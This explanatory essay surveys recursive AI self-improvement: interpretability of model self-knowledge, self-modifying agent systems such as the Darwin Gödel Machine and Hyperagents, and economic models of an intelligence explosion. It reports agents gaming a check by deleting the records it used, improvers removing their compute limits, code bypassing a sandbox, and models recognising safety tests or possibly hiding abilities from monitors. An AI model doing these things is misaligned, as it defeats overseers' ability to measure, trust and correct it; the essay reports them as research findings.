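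*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the reports of injected concepts to two stages in the network. One group of features makes the model answer "no" by default, and another group, which responds to many kinds of disturbance, suppresses the first. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processing in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results well. This evidence suggests that the model can detect that something is wrong without understanding how its own network works.

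### How much of a network reaches words

Researchers at Anthropic have measured how much of a concept's representation a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised for general readers in July, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, and *h*_final the activations at the last layer, from which the network scores every word it might say next. The researchers calculated

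J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

which shows how a small change in *h* affects the last layer. They averaged over a thousand prompts and over present and later positions in the text. Multiplying *h* by J and applying the network's own scoring step gives a ranked list of the words that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later.

The lens can show steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. They could also change what the model reported. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". After they replaced the soccer component with one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

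In the most relevant experiment, researchers split the representation of each concept into a combination of up to 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variation. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the word directions brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

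This result is partly built into the method. The lens picks out directions that lead to words, so the remainder should have less effect on words, but the difference is still strikingly large. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

If the finding holds, even an honest model could describe only a small part of what happens inside it. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the lens showed the label "adjective" only when the researchers asked about the part of speech. The network was using the grammatical rule while the rule's name was not available for it to report. Lindsey also notes that models can give false accounts of how they do arithmetic. Models seem least able to report the automatic processing that a machine would most need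 to understand to redesign itself.

### A tool for checking machines, or for improving them

Interpretability is the study of the insides of neural networks, and many researchers in the field hope it will let people check a machine without relying on what it reports about itself. Anthropic's researchers found "secretly" and "trick" in the lens readings of a model trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests, the readings included "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the representations behind these readings, some models behaved badly in ways they had previously concealed. Binder and colleagues hope that people could simply ask a model about its goals and trust the answer.

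The same knowledge could provide the self-model that Minsky thought a self-improving program would need. The machine would not have to be good at introspection. Early in the training of the model that Rubin and colleagues studied, their classifier found the disturbed sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. An outside tool can therefore reveal much more than a model's answers do, and an AI agent with a copy of its own weights could use one as well as a person could. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites several projects that already train language models to interpret activations or weights.

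Self-knowledge could also help a model evade checks. Lindsey warns that it might make deception more sophisticated, and Bozoukov and colleagues worry that a model could use self-knowledge to hide its abilities during tests.

For now, interpretability probably helps people check AI systems more than it helps anyone redesign them. The word "trick" in a lens reading is reason enough to stop and investigate, even if nobody knows which weights produced it. To redesign the network, an engineer would need to know what changing those weights would do. But Anthropic's researchers have already begun to change models as well as read them. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding concepts from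 its activations. An AI system doing research could use the same technique to improve its successor at some other task.

A model may also be unsafe even when the lens finds nothing suspicious. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it misses most of the model's activity. If developers trained a model until "trick" no longer appeared, they might teach it to represent the same plan in a form that the lens can't detect.

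### Does improvement need self-understanding?

Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to read and understand itself. They compare today's models to von Neumann's machines below the critical size, which can build only simpler machines. They prove that a finite, self-contained program able to direct any change to itself must include a full description of itself and a means of carrying out that description. They suggest that below this threshold, improvement will remain partial, depend on people, or reverse. They point out that when models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse.

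The proof is about programs that can make every possible change to themselves, and a machine could improve a great deal without that ability. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that today's models fall below the threshold, or that a program above it would improve. Their evidence also seems to point to a different limitation. If revision fails without outside feedback, the model lacks a reliable way to recognise an improvement, which was Minsky's other requirement, and a better self-model would not necessarily provide one.

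People have improved language models for years while understanding very little of what the weights do. Their method is less blind than Friedberg's, because training calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly different. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, training lowers that weight a little. For tiny changes, this calculation provides the kind of prediction a self-model is supposed to provide. It doesn't explain why the error would change, and it is unreliable for large changes, but repeating these small adjustments enough times has produced models that can prove new theorems.

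A machine could use the same method to build its successor. It would need chips, data, time and a good measure of success, as people do, so it could not rewrite itself quickly. Optimists can take some comfort in this, because people can see and control large training runs more easily than a program's edits to its own files. Pessimists can answer that a machine could then improve on itself without understanding its own weights, and that it would know no better than its makers whether its successor had the same goals.

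## What have systems that rewrite their own code achieved?

Most AI systems that have improved themselves so far rewrote their scaffold without changing their weights. Several became much better at writing software, and at least one also became better at producing improved versions of itself. People chose the tests in every case. The table shows what each of the main systems could change.

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed |
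|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023 | Scaffold | The model and the scoring function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Scaffold | The models, the tests, and the rules for choosing which agent to build on |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Code used in training (among other programs) | The scoring function, which people supply |
| SEAL, 2025 | Weights | The method of updating the weights |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 2025, and Mendel Gödel Machine, 2026 | Scaffold | The model, the tests and the search rules |
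| Hyperagents, 2026 | Scaffold, including the part that makes the changes | The models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing agents |

### An improver that works on itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so the researchers could run it on itself. They judged each new improver by the solutions it produced to a puzzle in which certain bits of a ten-bit string determine the string's label. The solver has to predict the labels of new strings from examples that are sometimes mislabeled.

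Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average result rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This pattern resembles von Neumann's idea of a critical size, although three models are too few to locate a threshold.

GPT-4 did not see the puzzle while it rewrote the improver, so it could not tailor its changes to the puzzle. The researchers then tried one of the better improvers on five other problems, and it beat the original on all of them. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, the average score rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but on a problem about where to place facilities it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent. Some of GPT-4's ideas were established search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

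### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool that runs commands and another that can view, create or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats five steps.

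1. It chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200 on the harder of two tests.
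5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent in the first step is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solved only a fifth of its tasks. The system therefore returns to weak agents now and then. This proved useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

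The machine is not fully self-contained. It relied on o1 to diagnose its failures because o1 reasoned better than the other models available, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why an agent couldn't do this itself. They also showed o1 the official tests for each failed task. The agents never saw these tests, but the answers could still have ended up in their code through o1's diagnoses. The researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

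### What the machine gained, and why

One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The starting agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 20 per cent of the bugs, and the best descendant fixed 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

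Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in the table come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

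The fourth row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version the agents got better at fixing bugs, but the agent that rewrote them stayed the same. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so letting improved agents make the changes added at most 11. Even that gain is uncertain, because a score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the full system cost more than twice as much to run. In the full system, 51 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the changes, which is more direct evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves.

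Most of the improvements would be familiar to programmers. The agents gained the ability to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They tried again when a solution was empty or changed only the test files. Later they produced several solutions and used a model to pick the best. Human engineers had already built good scaffolds of this kind. One of them, OpenHands, solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. The machine had roughly matched the best public scaffold designed by hand but was still behind the best commercial ones.

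The SWE-bench Verified benchmark was also less reliable than it seemed in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Old and new agents faced the same tests, so these faults don't explain the rise in scores from 20 to 50 per cent. But a system that learns from its failures could change its code for no good reason when a correct solution is marked wrong.

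### A better scaffold for other models

Zhang and colleagues tested the evolved scaffolds again with other models to see whether the machine's improvements helped elsewhere or had merely adapted it to one model or one test.

| Test on which the scaffold evolved | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
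| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The researchers conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains on Polyglot amount to about three tasks out of 225. Results were similarly uneven when they kept the models and switched the tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

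Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, but three times as well in the evolved one. The newer model evidently had abilities that the crude file editor prevented it from using. If most of the gain came from removing such obstacles, it should level off once they are gone, and further progress would have to come from better weights. The researchers accept that the underlying model limits what the system can do, but argue that tools, external memory and parallel attempts will still help with tasks harder than today's tests. They did not run the system long enough to see where its gains would stop.

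### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well, but an agent that scores well may have poor descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper that includes a survey of such systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by rating each agent on the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 28 of 40. The combined success rate is 32 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B, so the system will usually build on B. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this kind of rating perfectly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate the rating from a limited number of tests.

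*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but gave the parent agent better evidence about what to change. Earlier systems showed it one failed attempt at a time. If a task needs five abilities, a failure could come from any of them. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities, a fault common to both failures must be in one of those two. The Mendel system therefore sometimes shows an agent its attempts at two tasks. At other times it shows the agent an attempt at the same task by another agent from a different branch of the archive.

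Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 trials on single tasks. The last two tests in the table used scaffolds that had evolved on Polyglot.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
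| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

In the first row, the two systems differ by three tasks, which could easily be luck. The last two rows are better evidence that the Mendel system found general improvements, because neither system had practised on those tests. The Huxley system did worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that some of its Polyglot gains were specific to Polyglot. But Liu and colleagues ran their competitor's system themselves, and they acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could report.

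Before any self-modification, the Qwen agent solved 68 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, a higher share than the best Darwin Gödel agent of 2025 solved. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, and OpenAI's audit found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Even so, better models probably raised these scores more than self-modification did, and none of these systems changed its model.

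Other designs change different parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two systems that modify themselves while running, as some programs of the 1940s did. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent revises its tools while it works on a bug. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves its rules for exploring by replaying records of past searches, which is the opposite of what the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

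### Improving the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at changing itself only because changing itself is a programming task. An agent that improved at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence by combining the agent that does a task and the agent that makes changes into one program that could edit both.

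On Polyglot, the new system did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it was more useful outside programming. It predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers with 71 per cent accuracy on new papers. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand reached 59 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format.

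One experiment tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new task. The researchers took change-making agents that had developed on paper review and robot training, stopped them from changing further, and asked each to improve an agent that graded solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Within 50 attempts, the typical best grader reached 62 per cent accuracy. With the original change-making agent, the typical best grader still scored zero.

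The experienced agents had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons, though no person had told them to. According to one note, an earlier correction had gone too far and made the paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of submissions.

This is good evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve. However, the advantage of experience from other tasks shrank with time. After 200 rounds of changing themselves, agents with that experience scored 64 per cent on olympiad grading and agents without it scored 61 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Experience helped the agents improve sooner, but there is little sign that it raised the level they finally reached. In another run, the system started with a strong human-designed grader and raised its accuracy on the full test only from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do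 not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Changing the training code or the weights

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has improved part of the training process for Google's own models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes the better ones, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the results. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

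Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do one of the matrix multiplications used to train its Gemini models. This step became 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so they had helped to shorten the training of their successors. The step must have taken only about 5 per cent of the training time before the change, so any saving larger than that would have to come from other parts of the process.

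An evaluator can easily measure speed, but other goals take much more human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after starting an experiment.

A model can also help to change its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model is given new information and writes its own training material from it. It might turn an article into a list of separate facts, for example. The model can also choose settings, such as how strongly each example should change the weights. An ordinary training procedure then updates the weights, and the researchers test the updated model on a task. When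 the material leads to better results, further training makes the model more likely to write material of that kind.

SEAL's updates last, unlike information in a prompt, which is gone when the conversation ends. The researchers tested the method on absorbing facts and on learning new tasks from a few examples, and called it a promising step. SEAL does not require the model to understand its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, but SEAL lets it choose only the data and settings for a fixed procedure. Unlike changing a scaffold, training that adds one ability can damage another, because each weight affects many abilities. The damage goes unnoticed unless someone tests for it.

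### When the score rises but the work does not improve

Some of these systems found ways to score well without doing the task better. The clearest example comes from an extra experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When an agent's history grew long, Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and result instead of using a tool. Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce this behaviour, and an automatic check scored each agent from 0 to 2.

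One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it did so by no longer keeping the records that the check relied on. The researchers had told the agents to leave these records alone and had hidden the checking code from them. Agents cheated this way more often when the code was not hidden.

Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem with the Self-Taught Optimizer. They first put limits on its computing budget in the improver's own instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function. They also measured how often the models' code bypassed a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it.

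A misleading score does more harm when a program uses it to decide what to keep, as Eurisko's credit-stealing rule showed. The agent that disabled the check scored higher than the one that made real progress, so a system that always built on its highest scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. That agent's descendants would have inherited the trick, and nobody could have detected the problem from later scores because the check no longer worked.

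The danger grows if the system can also change its own test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the tests fixed, partly for safety, but they suggest letting future systems change how they evaluate themselves. Such a system could raise its score by making the test easier, and it would have no internal way to distinguish this from progress. The researchers also note that agents can still game the scores they train on when the final test tasks are hidden from them. Tasks such as reviewing papers are especially vulnerable because they have no objectively right answer to check against.

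Researchers caught the cheating agent, and optimists can fairly cite this. The system ran in a sandbox and its archive recorded every change, so the researchers could trace exactly what the agent had done. They caught it by reading short programs in ordinary code, from a run of 150 rounds. Cheating would be much harder to catch among thousands of agents, or if the changes were to a model's weights.

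## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

The agents that rewrote their own code in 2025 and 2026 became better programmers, but nobody has shown that their progress sped up. The pessimists' argument depends on progress speeding up a great deal. Most early writers, including Good, assumed that it would, but economists who study research have a simple model of when progress would accelerate and when it would slow down.

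### A model of research that feeds on itself

Let I stand for all the research anyone has done on some software, and S for how capable the software is. The model supposes that

S = I^r.

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when I doubles once. With r = 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as capable. With r = 0.5, making the software twice as capable takes four times as much research.

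Suppose also that AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and that the rate of research is proportional to S. We can then calculate the length of each doubling in four steps.

1. For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because raising that factor to the power r gives 2.
2. The next doubling begins with 2^(1/r) times as much research already done, and I has to grow by the same factor again. So this doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
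3. The software is now twice as capable as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so it does research twice as fast.
4. The new doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 40 months |
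| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 | 99 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, any number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. The software would then be infinitely capable, which is impossible, so the model must break down before that point and can describe only how an explosion begins.

Each doubling takes more research than the last, whatever the value of r. With r = 2 it takes 41 per cent more, and progress speeds up only because the software has become twice as fast at research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that improvements in research generally can take more and more work and still arrive sooner. An explosion therefore doesn't require improvements to get easier, as long as the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

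An r only slightly above 1 would not look much like an explosion for years, because the early doublings would take almost as long as they would at r = 1. With r = 1.07, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable, take 99 months instead of the 120 they would take at r = 1.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on acceleration

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposed that people would build the first machine with human-level intelligence by a method they could easily improve. A more intelligent machine could improve the method further. Chalmers also assumed a "proportionality thesis", that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could design one at least 10 per cent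 more intelligent than itself, and so on.

Chalmers considered the objection that each improvement might be smaller than the last. He replied that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results, since Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But his example compares two people facing the same problem, and the objection is that the next problem will be harder. The thesis also concerns the size of each step, not its duration. If every step added 10 per cent but took twice as long as the one before, there would be no explosion.

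In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written after a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) looked to history for evidence about the returns. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, so that historical observations could prove the curve wrong.

One of its arguments is about human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So improvements to the brain, at least over that range, did not become drastically harder to find. Brains also kept growing, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved.

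For decades, engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip roughly every two years, while their own brains stayed the same. Another argument is that if the engineers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have made them faster, so the next would have come sooner. The model above describes this change, from researchers who work at a fixed speed to researchers whose speed rises with their results.

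The chip argument explains why past progress is a poor guide to what machines could do once they ran the research themselves. But it doesn't give a value for r, and neither does the evolution of the brain, because natural selection involves no research and an ape with a slightly better brain did not produce the next mutation any faster.

### Chollet and Thorstad against it

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain produces intelligence only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably function poorly, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. In his view, if only the brain or only an AI system's software improved, its surroundings would soon limit what it could do.

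Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since it produces the computers and methods that scientists use. By his account, its progress has still been roughly steady, even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially. Hall had used science as his example of a learner with no upper limit. Both could be right, since something can keep improving forever without improving any faster.

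Language models have weakened part of Chollet's case. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and engineers connect them to tools, so they begin with much of the culture he thought an isolated machine would lack. The history of science is also an imperfect test, because science did not make scientists' brains any faster. Yudkowsky made the same point about chip engineers. But Chollet was right that nobody can get new facts about the world by thinking alone, and AI research depends on such facts too.

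The philosopher David Thorstad focused on growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that a claim as surprising as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, which Good and Chalmers had not provided. In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first. Growth also meets bottlenecks, because a process can only go as fast as its slowest necessary part.

His case draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that doubling chip density now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

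That figure is compatible with a high r, and therefore with an explosion. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the same decades, which makes r about 5. In farming, crop yields grew much more slowly than the research behind them, so r was below 1. Ideas got harder to find in both industries, so Thorstad's premise is not enough to tell whether progress would accelerate. That depends on how much harder ideas get to find, which has to be measured in AI software rather than in chips or crops.

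### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of results by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

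Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an influential estimate of this kind in 2025. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and asked whether software progress alone could then keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden developed the estimate further in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill made their own for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied chess programs in 2024. The table uses Tadepalli's comparison of the results.

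| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1 to 4 |

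Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. The data are also too rough to justify the decimal places. For their language-model estimate, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies would miss what those companies learned from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly than company staff, so including it would raise r. Nobody has good yearly figures for software progress either, so the estimates assume that software improved at a constant rate.

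On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader worried that people would mistake the formality of the calculations for evidence.

Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might mislead. Economists designed the model for whole economies, where research grows by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would increase it by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. As Ho and Whitfill point out, an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

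### Why faster thinking may add little

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. Suppose a team spends one day planning an experiment and nine days running it. If AI systems plan a thousand times faster, the cycle shrinks from ten days to just over nine, and the team completes only about 11 per cent more experiments. This compute bottleneck may be the optimists' best reason to expect that better software alone will not cause an intelligence explosion.

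Good researchers can partly get round it by discarding bad ideas before testing them, designing experiments that answer several questions at once, or testing an idea on a small model and predicting how it would work on a large one. The dispute is about how much these methods can help.

Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory would increase its ratio of chips to researchers to produce the same amount of research as cheaply as possible. The table shows what happens if a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. It assumes that the laboratory starts with one unit of each and that the two have equal weight.

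| Elasticity | Relation between researchers and chips | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needed in fixed proportions | No increase |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 times |
| 1 | Borderline case | 32 times |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 330 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output. In the second row, a million times as many researchers would only double the output.

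Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

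The second estimate, from nearly the same data, was −0.10. In theory the figure cannot be negative, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu reached it by assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as their company's biggest models, rather than computation in general. Those models have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, as we would expect if large experiments were essential.

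The two estimates conflict because they are based on different definitions of the second input, each reasonable for some kinds of research. An improvement to code may need only a quick test, but a new training method may work on small models and fail on large ones, which only a large experiment will reveal.

The data cannot show which definition is better. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computation has changed much over time.

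An elasticity below 1 would make an explosion on fixed chips very unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that it would require each advance to make the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would make progress at an accelerating rate. They find this implausible, and it hasn't happened so far.

Ho and Whitfill also worked out the borderline case, an elasticity of 1. They guess that about two-thirds of the money companies spend on AI research goes on computation. Doubling the researchers alone would then raise research output by only 26 per cent, and every estimate of r would have to be divided by three. Their highest central estimate, 1.89 for language models, would fall to 0.63. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 13.7 and 15.7 months, instead of 8.7 and 6.2.

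All these calculations assume a fixed number of chips, but AI companies keep buying more. Progress can therefore continue, and even accelerate, without an explosion in software. But its pace would then depend on factories, power stations and investment, which cannot double in a month.

### Two calculations from 2026

In two papers from autumn 2026, researchers asked whether current AI progress is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to more research and still better algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on many tests.

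They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that algorithms have improved in proportion to research effort, so r is about 1. For progress to keep its pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to double the research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

The actual figure seems to be below 15 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic later said that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken roughly a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

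The nine per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is evidence against an explosion already under way, but it is little help in predicting the next few years.

They also describe ways an acceleration could begin and then fade. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, and AI can speed up only the half of the work that is easy to test. If that half becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 55 hours, but even a millionfold speed-up can't bring it below 50. The same kind of limit applied when AlphaEvolve sped up one small step of Gemini's training. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

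An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI systems could improve very fast at tasks that are easy to score, such as mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms, while improving slowly at work with no quick test. The pessimists' argument depends on broader progress, because a machine would need more than good algorithms to overcome human resistance.

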